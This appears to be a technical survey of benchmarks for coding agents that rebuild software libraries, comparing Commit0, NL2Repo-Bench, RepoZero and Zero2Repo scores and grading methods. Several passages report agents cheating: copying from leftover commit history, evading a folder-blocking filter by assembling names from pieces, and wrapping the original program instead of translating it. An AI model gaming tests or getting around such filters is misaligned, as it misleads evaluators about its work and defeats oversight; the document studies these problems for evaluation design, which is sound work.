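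The index's published Commit0 scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, which implies that it uses the 16 lite libraries and counts a library only if all its tests pass. If so, its scores are not comparable with the average pass rates above. In Geng and Neubig's study, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.1 percent as a single agent but completed only three libraries, which would be 18.8 percent on the index.

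The original code left in the version history had inflated the early scores. Three researchers at Carnegie Mellon discovered the problem with Hodoscope, a tool that groups similar agent actions and picks out those typical of particular models. It found an unusual cluster of commands for viewing old commits. OpenHands removed the history and ran the models again, and Neubig reported the new scores on February 20, 2026:

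| Model | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% (10 libraries) | 50.0% (8) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% (8) | 18.8% (3) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% (5) | 18.8% (3) |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% (4) | 12.5% (2) |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% (3) | 6.2% (1) |

MiniMax-M2.5 had clearly been copying, since it also took almost four times as long after the fix. Neubig suspects that the other models copied to a lesser degree. That is plausible because they all completed fewer libraries after the fix, but the drop was only two libraries each, and DeepSeek finished faster without the history. Geng and Neubig's results for MiniMax 2.5 look unaffected, as their single agent completed only two libraries.

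These February figures are the latest greenfield scores in OpenHands' posts. Three months after the launch, Michelini and Neubig reported in *The OpenHands Index* that Claude and GPT models led the category, but they gave no numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 ranks first in a June 2, 2026 snapshot of the index on Hugging Face, but its score of 71.88 is an average over all five categories.

Commit0 gives agents a skeleton that already settles most of the design, so "greenfield" is only a loose description of the task. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that the skeleton changes how helper agents are best used. They told a lead agent to use its helpers only for planning, only for writing code or only for checking it. On ProgramBench, which provides no skeleton, planning gave the most improvement for the money. On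 the Commit0 libraries, writing code was the best use of helpers in eight of ten settings, and planning was never clearly best. They explain that the skeleton already serves as a plan. They treat the result as a rough indication because the comparison used 16 libraries and one run per setting.

Agents on Commit0 can also run the tests they are scored on, so they never have to judge for themselves whether the program is finished. Lyu and colleagues did not use Commit0 in their own study for this reason. "Large-scale implementation" would describe the benchmark better.

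### How close the lite set is to being solved

By October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved a full pass on 12 of the 16 libraries in the lite set, according to Samway and colleagues. The best model of 2024 had completed none. They consider the set close to saturation, meaning that scores are almost too high to separate good systems from better ones, and they suspect that training on these public libraries is part of the reason. With only four libraries left to complete, the set is a weak test of whether a team is better than a single agent.

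Hardly anyone seems to run the full set of 54 libraries, and the 15.25 percent that OpenHands scored in 2024 may still be the latest published result. Two recent studies cover part of the set. One of them, *The Code of Theseus* (2026), tests whether agents can rebuild software from recovered design documents. It uses the lite set and other libraries of up to about 8,000 lines, minus two that failed during setup, for a total of 29. This leaves out the largest libraries.

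*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) mainly tests whether automatic warnings about overly complicated functions lead agents to write simpler code. It uses 25 libraries and four smaller models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and withholds the official tests from the agents, which have to write their own. In about 15 percent of the runs, the official tests could not load or finish, which counts as a score of zero. The warnings reduced the share of complexity in overly complicated functions, partly because agents split them up, but had no detectable effect on the pass rate.

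Hiding the tests was difficult. A filter was supposed to block commands that mentioned forbidden folders, but agents routinely got past it by assembling the folder names from pieces. Chapados and colleagues excluded 36 of the 1,900 runs because the agent had reached hidden material or finished library code.

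## NL2Repo-Bench: from a written specification to an installable package

In NL2Repo-Bench, the agent starts with an empty folder instead of Commit0's skeleton. It gets one document describing a Python library and has to write the whole library without seeing the tests. A group from ByteDance, Peking University and several other institutions released the benchmark in December 2025 with 104 tasks. ICML, a machine learning conference, has since accepted the paper.

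The original libraries have between 300 and 120,000 lines of code, and the largest categories are system tools and data processing. To be included, a project had to pass all its own tests, have at least ten stars on GitHub, and have been created or updated within the past three years. The low star requirement means the benchmark can include much more obscure projects than Commit0 does, but old and famous projects can also qualify if they were updated recently.

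### Writing the specification from the code

Human annotators write each specification by working backward from the finished library. They install it, run its tests, then run a scanner that lists every class, function and constant with its file and signature (name, inputs and output). They describe what each item does, sometimes starting from an AI draft, and must check every detail against the source code.

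The result averages about 18,800 tokens. It gives an overview of the project, the packages it depends on, the full directory layout without the tests, a guide to the API, and examples for some important functions. If `slugify` belonged to a small library called webtext, the core of its specification might look like this:

```text
Directory structure
    webtext/__init__.py
    webtext/slugs.py

Import
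    from webtext.slugs import slugify

slugify(title: str) -> str        in webtext/slugs.py
    Turns a title into the form used in web addresses.
    Converts the text to lowercase, splits it at any run
    of spaces and joins the words with hyphens.
```

The annotators took the import lines from the hidden tests, because a rebuild that used different names or locations would fail those tests. The group also had strong agents attempt each task. A senior engineer reviewed the failures, and the group corrected the specification or the test environment when either was at fault.

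### What the grader runs and what it forgives

For each task, the group prepared a Docker image in which the original library passes all its tests. They also relaxed build rules unrelated to how the software works. For example, some libraries fail to install without a README file, so the group removed the check or supplied a dummy file.

When the agent finishes, the harness copies the agent's folder into this image. It then restores the original packaging files and tests, according to the Zero2Repo paper by Yang and colleagues. Python's installer reads packaging files to find what a package contains and which other packages it needs.

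Next, the harness runs pytest, a testing tool that first collects the tests by importing each test file and listing the tests inside, and then runs them. If the agent had put `slugify` in `webtext/text.py`, the import at the top of the test file would fail, and pytest could not collect any test in that file.

By default, pytest would then stop without running any tests. NL2Repo-Bench instead runs the tests that pytest collected, since a few bad imports would otherwise give a mostly working library a score of zero. The benchmark's main score is the average pass rate over the 104 tasks.

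This procedure is lenient about packaging. An agent could forget to list a dependency, or write a packaging file that makes installation fail, and restoring the original file would hide the mistake. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the agent can produce an installable package, even though *NL2Repo-Bench* describes that as the goal. Zero2Repo, by contrast, leaves the packaging to the agent. NL2Repo-Bench is much stricter about names and locations than about packaging, since a correct function in the wrong file receives no credit.

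### The first results

The best average in the original study was 40.2 percent. The table shows nine of its twelve combinations of model and harness, with average pass rates by the size of the original library:

| Model (harness) | All 104 | Up to 1,500 lines | 1,500 to 4,000 | Over 4,000 | Full passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Claude Code) | 40.2% | 51.8% | 44.5% | 25.1% | 3 |
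| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (OpenHands) | 39.9% | 55.3% | 43.0% | 21.4% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenHands) | 37.0% | 53.1% | 41.3% | 16.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Cursor) | 34.2% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 16.8% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (OpenHands) | 27.6% | 43.1% | 29.1% | 12.9% | 1 |
| Kimi K2 (OpenHands) | 22.7% | 40.8% | 20.2% | 11.6% | 3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenHands) | 21.7% | 38.4% | 20.7% | 9.6% | 1 |
| GLM-4.6 (OpenHands) | 17.5% | 34.4% | 15.5% | 6.5% | 2 |
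| Qwen3 Thinking (OpenHands) | 13.8% | 25.0% | 11.3% | 6.5% | 1 |

Every model's score on the largest libraries was less than half its score on the smallest. Which model ranks first also depends on the scoring method, since Claude Sonnet 4 completed the most libraries but had a lower average score than its successor. With so few libraries completed, this difference could easily be luck.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged between 39.2 and 40.2 percent in all three harnesses tested, and NL2Repo-Bench concludes from this that the harness hardly matters. That holds for the average, but results for particular kinds of software varied much more between harnesses. On the ten web development libraries, the same model scored 56.9 percent in Claude Code, 44.0 in Cursor and 37.3 in OpenHands.

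### How the agents fail

Some agents stopped too soon. Qwen3 Thinking declared itself finished within 100 steps on 49 percent of the tasks. The researchers suspect that it reasoned that its code worked instead of running it. GPT-5 never declared the work finished on 84.5 percent of the tasks, typically because it paused to ask whether it should continue and nobody was there to answer. Its score of 21.7 percent is therefore a poor measure of how well it can program. A harness that automatically replied "yes, continue" might have raised the score considerably.

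Broken imports were another common problem. Agents left out `__init__.py`, the file that conventionally marks a folder as a Python package, or lost track of which modules depended on which. A function's code could be correct and still fail every test. In other cases the imports worked, but a function took different inputs from those the tests supplied.

NL2Repo-Bench also reports that agents lost track of the overall plan during long runs. Some edited file after file without testing, while others kept listing folders and rereading files without changing anything. Models that used the harness's task list more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71. This is weak evidence that planning helps, because it comes from only nine models, and GPT-5 devoted the largest share of its actions to the task list. Raising the step limit from 50 to 200 improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's results,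 but raising it further barely helped.

When the group showed the tests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, the agent's average score rose from 40.2 to 59.4 percent, and its full passes rose from 3 to 18. The group emphasizes that the score still stayed below 60 percent, which they take as a sign of deeper limits in coordinating a large project. But full passes increased sixfold, so many of the earlier failures were probably small mismatches that the agent could fix once it saw the tests. The gain was smallest on the largest libraries, at about 10 points, which fits the group's explanation better.

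### Scores in 2026

Average pass rates have risen a lot since then. *From Repositories to Training Environments* lists Claude Opus 5 at 75.3 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.8, Qwen3.8-Max at 55.9, GLM-5.2 at 48.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 33.4.

Full passes are still uncommon. E2E-SWE tested 13 models on all 104 tasks without internet access. Claude Opus 5 completed 23 libraries (22.1 percent), Claude Fable 5 completed 20, and every other model completed between 8 and 15.

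All 13 models had fewer full passes on NL2Repo-Bench than on E2E-SWE, even though E2E-SWE's projects are typically larger and the models wrote more for them. E2E-SWE infers that the NL2Repo-Bench tasks are probably not more complex. The difference may come from NL2Repo-Bench's borrowed tests, which can depend on details of the original code, while E2E-SWE's tests do not.

Training on similar tasks can also raise the score considerably. *From Repositories to Training Environments* turned other open-source projects into rebuilding tasks and trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on a larger model's successful attempts at 5,577 of them. The small model's NL2Repo-Bench score rose from 23.8 to 46.4 percent, slightly above GPT-5.5's 45.1. On four other benchmarks for software and command-line work, it gained only 1.3 to 6.8 points and remained far behind GPT-5.5. Much of what it learned therefore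 seems specific to rebuilding libraries from this kind of specification.

### CodeTeam and the tests that never loaded

*CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more organized team of agents could do better. Four "architect" agents each propose a design, and another agent chooses one and turns it into a contract listing every file, its public functions, its dependencies and the agent responsible for it. Developer agents then write the files, and a testing agent writes its own temporary tests and sends failures back for repair.

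CodeTeam was compared with six other workflows, all using the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. Each workflow ran five times on every task, for a total of 520 attempts per workflow. CodeTeam had an average pass rate of 48.24 percent. CodeS, an earlier method that outlines the folders and files before filling in the code, scored 43.25 percent. A workflow in which a coordinator hands out tasks to workers scored 46.57 percent, and its difference from CodeTeam could be due to chance.

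CodeTeam also used over four times as much computing time as CodeS. When Wang and colleagues gave CodeS about the same amount, it reached 46.06 percent, so extra computation accounts for more than half of the original five-point gap. The repair loop seems to be the most useful part of CodeTeam, since removing it lowered the pass rate by about seven points on a subset of 24 tasks.

No workflow achieved a full pass in any of its 520 attempts. In 85 of CodeTeam's attempts, every test that pytest collected passed, but many other tests never loaded. These 85 attempts therefore averaged 64.16 percent on the full suite, and the lowest scored 36.36 percent.

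Suppose a suite has 20 tests, 12 in one file and 8 in another, and the second file fails to load. A rebuild that passes the first 12 has passed 100 percent of the tests that ran, but only 60 percent of the suite. If the grader divides by the number of tests that ran, an agent can raise its score by breaking an import, because difficult tests then drop out of the calculation. Wang and colleagues avoid this by dividing by a fixed total for each task. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026), a study of agents that set up existing projects so their tests can run, also fixes the number of tests in each project beforehand, so that an incomplete setup cannot shrink the suite.

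CodeTeam appears to have lost roughly twice as many points to tests that never loaded as to tests that ran and failed. The median suite had 24.5 tests, and the median attempt loaded 16, or about 65 percent. The average pass rate was 48 percent of the full suite. The estimate is rough because it combines medians with an average.

It is unclear why so many tests failed to load. Bad imports are the obvious explanation, but the harness recorded no collection errors in CodeTeam's runs. It is also surprising that no run passed a full suite, since every model in the original study completed at least one library, even Qwen3 Thinking, which averaged 13.8 percent. And CodeTeam did almost as well on the largest libraries (46.2 percent) as on the smallest (49.7), while every model in the original study did far worse on the large ones. Something in the test setup may have kept part of each suite from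 loading no matter what the agents wrote. If so, the lack of full passes is weak evidence about their ability, though a fixed total is still needed.

The agents' own tests did not reliably show whether a rebuild was complete. CodeTeam's testing agent approved 282 of 520 rebuilds, and the approved ones passed an average of 55.2 percent of the official tests. The ones it rejected averaged 40.0 percent.

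### How much of the design the specification gives away

*NL2Repo-Bench* presents its tasks as a test of design as well as programming, and says that its agents, unlike Commit0's, work "with no scaffolding or signatures". But its instructions for annotators require a signature and file location for every function, and the complete directory layout. An agent could use this information to recreate most of a skeleton before making any design decisions.

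The specification reveals more than Commit0 does about how the original developers divided the code into functions. Commit0 hides private helpers such as `split_words`, but NL2Repo-Bench's annotators were instructed to list every function outside the tests and describe what it does.

Some of this detail is unavoidable when the grader uses the original tests. If a test imports `slugify` from `webtext.slugs`, the specification has to give both names, because the agent could not reliably guess them. But it does not need to list functions that the tests never call, or explain how the code is divided among files that the tests never import. Zero2Repo's specifications fix only the interface that its tests use and leave the internal structure to the agent.

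An agent on NL2Repo-Bench still has to write the code inside each function, make the modules work together and decide when the library is finished, which is substantial work, especially without the official tests. But the specification mostly gave agents a detailed design, so the broken imports and missing files in the original study were largely failures to follow that design over a long run. They are weak evidence of whether the agents could have come up with a good design themselves.

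## RepoZero: rebuilding a library in another programming language

Commit0 and NL2Repo-Bench keep the library's original programming language, but Zhang and colleagues change it in RepoZero so that agents can't simply copy code they remember. The agent has to reproduce the behavior of a Python library in JavaScript, or of a C or C++ library in Rust. It passes only if its program prints exactly what the original prints.

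### One test program per task

Each task is built around a short program that calls the library. For the imaginary webtext library from the last section, it might look like this:

```python
import argparse
from webtext.slugs import slugify

parser = argparse.ArgumentParser()
parser.add_argument("--title", required=True)
args = parser.parse_args()
print(slugify(args.title))
```

The program takes a title on the command line and prints the web address form. The agent gets this file and four example tests. It has to write a JavaScript program that behaves the same way, and because it has no `slugify` to import, it has to write that as well:

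```javascript
export function slugify(title) {
  return title.toLowerCase().trim().split(/\s+/).join("-");
}
```

This JavaScript code closely follows the Python version from the introduction, but the agent needs to add `trim()`. Python's `split()` ignores spaces at either end of a text, while JavaScript's would lead to extra hyphens. Small differences like this can make the agent fail a whole task. Even printing a number is risky, since Python prints `1.0` where JavaScript prints `1`.

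Zhang and colleagues call the agent's input an API specification. In their published prompt, this specification seems to be the test program, and there is no separate place for documentation. Unless the agent remembers the library, it has to work out what an unfamiliar function does from the function's name, how the program uses it and the four examples.

The agent may use only the built-in features of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, or Rust's standard library. It may not install packages, read the original library's source or run code in the original language. Li, Ahmed and colleagues found that agents take such shortcuts when nothing forbids them, and described this in *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translating whole programs between languages. In an early trial without explicit rules, the agent Codex CLI had a pass rate of 99.5 percent, but on five of the ten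 projects it had only written a wrapper that ran the original program.

In the Rust tasks, the prompt also points the agent to a compiled copy of the original test program and suggests running it with any inputs to debug the rebuild. In the JavaScript tasks, the agent has only the four examples to check against.

### Generating 600 tasks automatically

A language model writes the test programs, each with 1 to 20 calls to the library, and then 60 sets of inputs for each program. The original library supplies the correct outputs. Zhang and colleagues run every test case 20 times and drop any whose output changes, as it would if the program printed the current time. On average, about 40 cases per program remain, and every program in the final set has at least 20. The result is 400 Python-to-JavaScript tasks and 200 C-to-Rust tasks.

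This method could produce many more tasks because nobody has to write tests by hand or translate existing ones. Zhang and colleagues concede that it does not guarantee the tasks' quality. As evidence that the tasks are sound, they point out that newer versions of the Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and MiniMax models generally score higher than older ones. That suggests the scores reflect general ability, but memorization could also raise them, since newer models may remember more code.

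### Scores by harness and difficulty

The main score is the share of tasks with a full pass. These are the seven models that Zhang and colleagues ran in both of their harnesses:

| Model | JavaScript, OpenHands | JavaScript, mini-SWE-agent | Rust, OpenHands | Rust, mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5% | 54.7% | 44.6% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 33.8% | 33.0% | 43.5% |
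| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.0% | 44.2% | 33.6% | 37.4% |
| GLM-5 | 27.5% | 45.5% | 23.5% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 43.8% | 32.5% | 39.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 22.7% | 30.6% | 28.5% | 25.4% |
| Ernie 5.0 | 19.5% | 20.8% | 14.0% | 20.0% |

Claude led in every column. Among five newer models that ran only in OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest in JavaScript, at 39.8 percent, and Kimi K2.6 scored highest in Rust, at 38.5 percent.

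Mini-SWE-agent did better in 13 of the 14 comparisons, by as much as 18 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its more sophisticated handling of the model's context. That explanation is a little odd, because Yang and colleagues chose the same harness for ProgramBench partly for its deliberately minimal design. The OpenHands version tested here was also very basic, with a command line as its only tool, so the full OpenHands would probably score higher.

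The models' scores differed more on harder tasks. In OpenHands, Claude completed 59.7 percent of the easy JavaScript tasks, 49.3 percent of the medium ones and 45.7 percent of the hard ones. GLM-5.1 completed 46.5 percent of the easy tasks and 16.5 percent of the hard ones.

Requiring a full pass also affects the ranking. On the Rust tasks in OpenHands, DeepSeek V3.2 had an average pass rate of 68.9 percent, slightly above Claude's 68.0, but its full-pass rate was 11 points lower. It evidently got many programs mostly right but failed a few cases.

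Pass rates also varied with the kind of library. In mini-SWE-agent, all seven models had their lowest average pass rates on data formats and serialization (converting data into a form that programs can store or send). Six of the seven did best on data structures. This may be because programming textbooks cover the standard data structures, while a data format can depend on many small conventions.

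The agents' programs seldom crashed, but about 40 percent of those that ran produced the wrong output. Some failed even the four examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues think the agents lost track of the prompt during long sessions. A harness that ran those examples before accepting a submission would easily have caught the failures on them.

The closest evidence for newer models comes from Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), in which agents also rewrite software in another language. Its scores are not comparable with RepoZero's, because the agent gets the source program and the main score is an average pass rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the leader on RepoZero, scored 39.9 percent on Code Migration, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.8 percent in late October 2026. Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.9 percent after Vals AI changed the harness and revised the tests, so scores depend heavily on the setup.

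Full passes were rare in the original version of Code Migration. Only Claude Fable 5 achieved any on the command-line programs, with 6 out of 120, although Vals AI seems to have made that count before adding Sonnet 5.5.

### ACE: a second agent that writes tests

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve the scores with a method called Agentic Code-Test Evolution (ACE). After the coding agent writes a first version, a second agent reads the test program and proposes five sets of inputs, including boundary values and likely errors. ACE runs the original Python program and the rebuild on these inputs and compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, the coding agent receives the failure message and an instruction to fix its existing code instead of starting over.

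They tested ACE with DeepSeek V3.1 on the JavaScript tasks:

| Rounds of testing and repair | OpenHands, full passes | OpenHands, average pass rate | mini-SWE-agent, full passes | mini-SWE-agent, average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 46.1% | 43.8% | 65.6% |
| One | 36.2% | 61.4% | 45.7% | 72.3% |
| Two | 42.9% | 61.6% | 52.1% | 72.9% |

With mini-SWE-agent, the second round raised the average pass rate by less than one point but full passes by more than six. Zhang and colleagues explain that it mostly repaired rare cases in programs that were already nearly correct. Such repairs add very little to the average pass rate.

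The 42.9 percent for OpenHands is less reliable than the other results. Its percentages for easy, medium and hard tasks match 45 of 88, 44 of 106 and 36 of 97, a total of only 291 tasks, while those from earlier rounds match the full 400. If a quarter of the tasks are missing, the score could be too high or too low. The eight-point gain in mini-SWE-agent seems to be based on all 400 tasks and is probably the better estimate. It is also much smaller than the 18 points DeepSeek gained by switching from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent without ACE.

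Some of the gain may come from the extra correct outputs ACE provides rather than from testing itself. An ordinary agent on the JavaScript tasks has the correct output for four inputs, and each round of ACE adds the correct outputs for five more. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary agent the same extra outputs. Zhang and colleagues could also have run ACE on the Rust tasks, where the ordinary agent can already consult the original program without limit.

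When software does not exist yet, there is no original program to produce the correct outputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest developing models that predict a program's output accurately enough to be used instead, which would be a much harder version of the same method.

### What a change of language prevents

Switching to another language stops an agent from pasting in remembered Python or C, but does much less to stop it from following a remembered design. The JavaScript `slugify` above has the same steps in the same order as the Python version, and a model that remembers how a large library is organized could translate that structure in the same way.

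Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* that models can remember the logic of code without reproducing its wording. They gave four open models the opening lines of functions from their training data and had a coding agent run each completion and the original on about ten inputs. A function's logic counted as memorized if the completion behaved like the original on at least 80 percent of the inputs, a version of the model from before that stage of training failed to do the same, and the two texts clearly differed. Between 0.3 and 3.4 percent of functions met all three conditions.

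That share is small, and the result is only indirect evidence about translation because the models were completing code in its original language. But Meeus and colleagues found more of this memorization where the training data contained many similar versions of a function. Code from a popular library probably has many similar versions, since other projects copy and adapt it.

Some libraries also have ports, which are existing versions in another language. RepoZero's prompts forbid specific JavaScript and Rust packages for particular libraries, presumably because those packages already do the same job. This keeps the agent from installing them, but the model may have trained on their source code and could then recall a solution already written in the target language.

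RepoZero's results do not show how much the language switch lowers scores, because there is no version of the tasks in the original language. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does make such a comparison, on a benchmark in which the agent starts from a vague request and can question a simulated user about the details. GLM-5.1 rebuilt projects from 11 other languages both in their original language and in Python. Its average pass rate was 26.6 percent in the original languages and 29.9 percent in Python. If its success came mainly from remembered text, the Python rate should have been lower.

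Scores rose for nine of the eleven languages, including by 17.3 points for C++ projects, but fell by 14.6 points for PHP. In ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues also found that forcing a switch of language raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

These results do not rule out recall. Models may write better Python than C++, which could outweigh what they lose by being unable to copy. RepoZero's JavaScript tasks rebuild Python libraries, so a drop in scores there could come from weaker JavaScript as easily as from lost recall. Changing the language makes a score harder to explain by word-for-word copying, but it is a poor way to measure how much copying there was.

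### How much of the library the agent rebuilds

Zhang and colleagues describe their tasks as re-implementing entire repositories from scratch. The agent starts without a skeleton and can organize its code as it likes, so it makes more design decisions than in NL2Repo-Bench. But the grader checks only what one test program prints. If webtext had fifty functions and the program called only `slugify`, the agent could ignore the other forty-nine.

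A single call can still require a lot of code, for example if it parses a complicated file format, but none of the tasks requires the complete library. "Reproducing part of a library's behavior" would describe the tasks more accurately.

In RepoMod-Bench, by contrast, the agent can read all the source code it translates but has to reproduce the whole program. Average pass rates fell from 91.3 percent on projects under 10,000 lines to 15.3 percent on those over 50,000. One common reason was that agents left out most of a large program. Taskwarrior, a task manager, has at least 52 commands, but Li and colleagues report that agents typically wrote only 10 to 12 of them. A single RepoZero-style test program that used only those commands would not have revealed that the rest were missing.

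## Zero2Repo: hidden tests and no partial credit

A RepoZero task covers only the part of a library that one test program calls. In Zero2Repo, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, the agent has to build a whole project in the original's programming language. It gets credit only if it passes every hidden test, and the test suites have between 80 and 585 tests. The 17 projects include a one-time password generator, a Git extension for storing large files, and NLTK, a toolkit for analyzing human language.

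### Two documents and an empty folder

The agent receives a requirements document, which describes each feature's normal behavior, edge cases and errors. It also receives an interface contract, which fixes the names of the packages, functions and commands the tests need, their inputs, and the types of results and errors. The agent decides everything else about the design, which gives it more freedom than in NL2Repo-Bench.

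The agent starts in an empty folder on a system with the programming language's tools and any packages the project needs already installed. It has two hours and can run any number of commands, including tests it writes itself. The grader does not install or compile anything, so the agent must leave a repository that is ready to run, with its configuration files and any compiled files the task calls for. To submit, the agent writes a one-line file in a set location. If it ends the session without that file, the attempt fails and the hidden tests never run.

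Zero2Repo keeps the agent's packaging files for grading, whereas NL2Repo-Bench replaces them. But Zero2Repo's grader does not install the project, so a mistake in a Python packaging file could go unnoticed unless a test depends on that file.

The tasks average about eight features each. For an original as large as NLTK, the requirements probably describe only part of the library.

### One requirement in a TOML parser

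The first task is to rebuild tomli, a Python library that reads configuration files in the TOML format. Yang and colleagues renamed it Tomlparse and test the rebuild with 302 hidden tests. Python normally stores numbers with a decimal point in binary, which cannot represent 0.1 exactly, so programs that need exact values use Python's `Decimal` type, which keeps the digits as written. The requirements document therefore says that users can supply their own converter for numbers with a decimal point, and that whole numbers must not go through it.

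The interface contract calls this option `parse_float`. A test for it could look like this:

```python
from decimal import Decimal
import tomlparse

def test_decimal_converter():
    data = tomlparse.loads("a = 1\nb = 0.1", parse_float=Decimal)
    assert data["b"] == Decimal("0.1")
    assert type(data["a"]) is int
```

An agent could easily write a parser that turns the text `0.1` into an ordinary Python number before passing it to the converter. The result would be 0.1000000000000000055 followed by many more digits, so the first check would fail. The converter has to receive the original text. A parser that sends every number's text through the converter would pass the first check but fail the second.

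The requirements for errors are just as specific. If the converter returns a list or a dictionary, the parser must raise a `ValueError`, but not a `TOMLDecodeError`, which is reserved for invalid documents. In Python, a `TOMLDecodeError` is a kind of `ValueError`, so a test that checked only for a `ValueError` would accept both. The requirements document lists confusing the two as a failure. Any one of these mistakes fails the whole task, and 14 of the 18 combinations of model and harness avoided them all.

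An agent may still recognize Tomli under its new name, because the requirements document illustrates the converter with the line `precision-matters = 0.982492`, which is also the example in Tomli's documentation. Python also comes with its own TOML parser, *tomllib*, which has the same `parse_float` option and the same rule about lists and dictionaries. The instructions forbid agents from using a built-in parser like this or comparing their output with it. A scan of the submitted files can detect a forbidden import, but not comparisons an agent made while working.

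### Turning a project into a task

For each task, Yang and colleagues choose an open-source project that installs successfully and has a test suite, and use a single fixed version of it. Language models then draft the two documents from its code, documentation and tests.

The models also rewrite the project's tests to use only the interface in the contract. This avoids the problem with private functions that Ding and colleagues raised about borrowed tests. The expected answers come from fixed examples or independent calculations. For instance, a test for the library that signs data computes the correct signature separately and compares it with the agent's.

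Next, the project and its authors are given new names. Click, a framework for command-line programs, becomes Optlyn, and NLTK becomes Lingora. A script then searches the public files for any original names that remain.

Before a task is released, its tests have to pass a reference version, which is the original code adapted to the new names. They also have to fail sabotaged versions, which may contain a deliberate bug, be empty or hollow, or use a forbidden shortcut. For Tomlparse, a suitable bug would be a converter that also changes whole numbers. If a sabotaged version passes, the tests need fixing.

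In each round of checks, a strong coding agent attempts the task, and reviewers look for gaps in the documents and weak tests. The first eleven tasks took one to four rounds. Reviewers caught a test suite that accepted a program that broke one of the stated rules, and an environment whose tools already included the original software. A person then spends one or two hours inspecting each task, which is much less work than having annotators write the specification by hand, as in NL2Repo-Bench.

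The reference version shows that the tests agree with the original code. Because it comes from that code, it can't show that the two documents contain enough information to pass the tests. The agents' results are better evidence on this point. On 16 of the 17 tasks, at least one combination of model and harness passed every test, so the documents for those tasks were evidently sufficient.

### A separate container for grading

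The hidden tests are never in the agent's container. After a valid submission, the harness copies the agent's folder into a fresh container without internet access, adds the tests and runs them. The agent therefore cannot read the tests or tamper with the program that runs them, and it never receives the result.

The fresh container also exposes a common kind of mistake. If the agent installs an extra package system-wide, its program runs in its own container, but the package is missing when the tests run because only the project folder is copied. Packages and compiled files inside the folder are copied with it.

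A full pass requires at least one test to run and every test to succeed. Zero2Repo gives no partial credit, so its results, unlike CodeTeam's pass rates, do not depend on which test total is used as the denominator.

To prevent copying, Yang and colleagues block code-hosting sites, stop package installers from fetching the original library, and scan each submission for imports of it. If the scan finds one, the agent gets a single chance to correct it. These measures are weaker than ProgramBench's, which cuts off internet access, because copies of popular code exist in many places. For example, Debian, a version of Linux, publishes tomli's files on its own site.

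### The October 2026 results

Yang and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness once on every task. OpenAI makes Codex, Anthropic makes Claude Code, and OpenCode is an open-source harness that works with models from many companies. The times and costs are totals for all 17 tasks:

| Model | Harness | Full passes | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 15 | 4h 13m | $80.57 |
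| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 14 | 9h 35m | $195.69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 12 | 5h 18m | $80.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 11 | 10h 14m | $178.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 10 | 6h 20m | $58.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | OpenCode | 9 | 5h 7m | $71.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 9 | 3h 45m | $16.48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | OpenCode | 9 | 13h 25m | $85.41 |
| Grok 4.7 | Cursor | 8 | 15h 20m | $78.99 |
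| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 7 | 4h 13m | $3.36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenCode | 6 | 5h 5m | $15.06 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | OpenCode | 6 | 29h 21m | $25.74 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 5 | 13h 35m | $84.59 |
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | 5 | 21h 29m | $13.43 |
| Hy4 Preview | OpenCode | 4 | 22h 10m | $24.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenCode | 2 | 16h 40m | $75.38 |
| Step 5 Preview | OpenCode | 1 | 15h 55m | $18.53 |
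| Seed 2.1 Turbo | OpenCode | 1 | 11h 0m | $6.87 |

GPT-6 Astra in Codex completed 15 of the 17 projects. It averaged about 15 minutes and less than $5 per project, so the two-hour limit hardly constrained it. Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode completed 14 at more than twice the cost.

Spending more did not reliably produce better results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed seven projects for $3.36 in total, or about 50 cents each, while DeepSeek V4 Pro completed two for $75.38. V4.1 Flash used about nine times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra in Codex, but its tokens were so cheap that it cost one twenty-fourth as much.

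### How much the harness matters

The ranking depends on the harness. In OpenCode, Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 14 projects to 12. With each model in its own developer's harness, Astra won by 15 to 11.

Yang and colleagues do not rank by average pass rate, but their results for individual tasks are enough to calculate it. These are the four models they ran in two harnesses:

| Model | Developer's harness | Full passes | Average pass rate | Full passes in OpenCode | Average pass rate in OpenCode |
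|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 15 | 99.8% | 12 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 11 | 99.5% | 14 | 99.6% |
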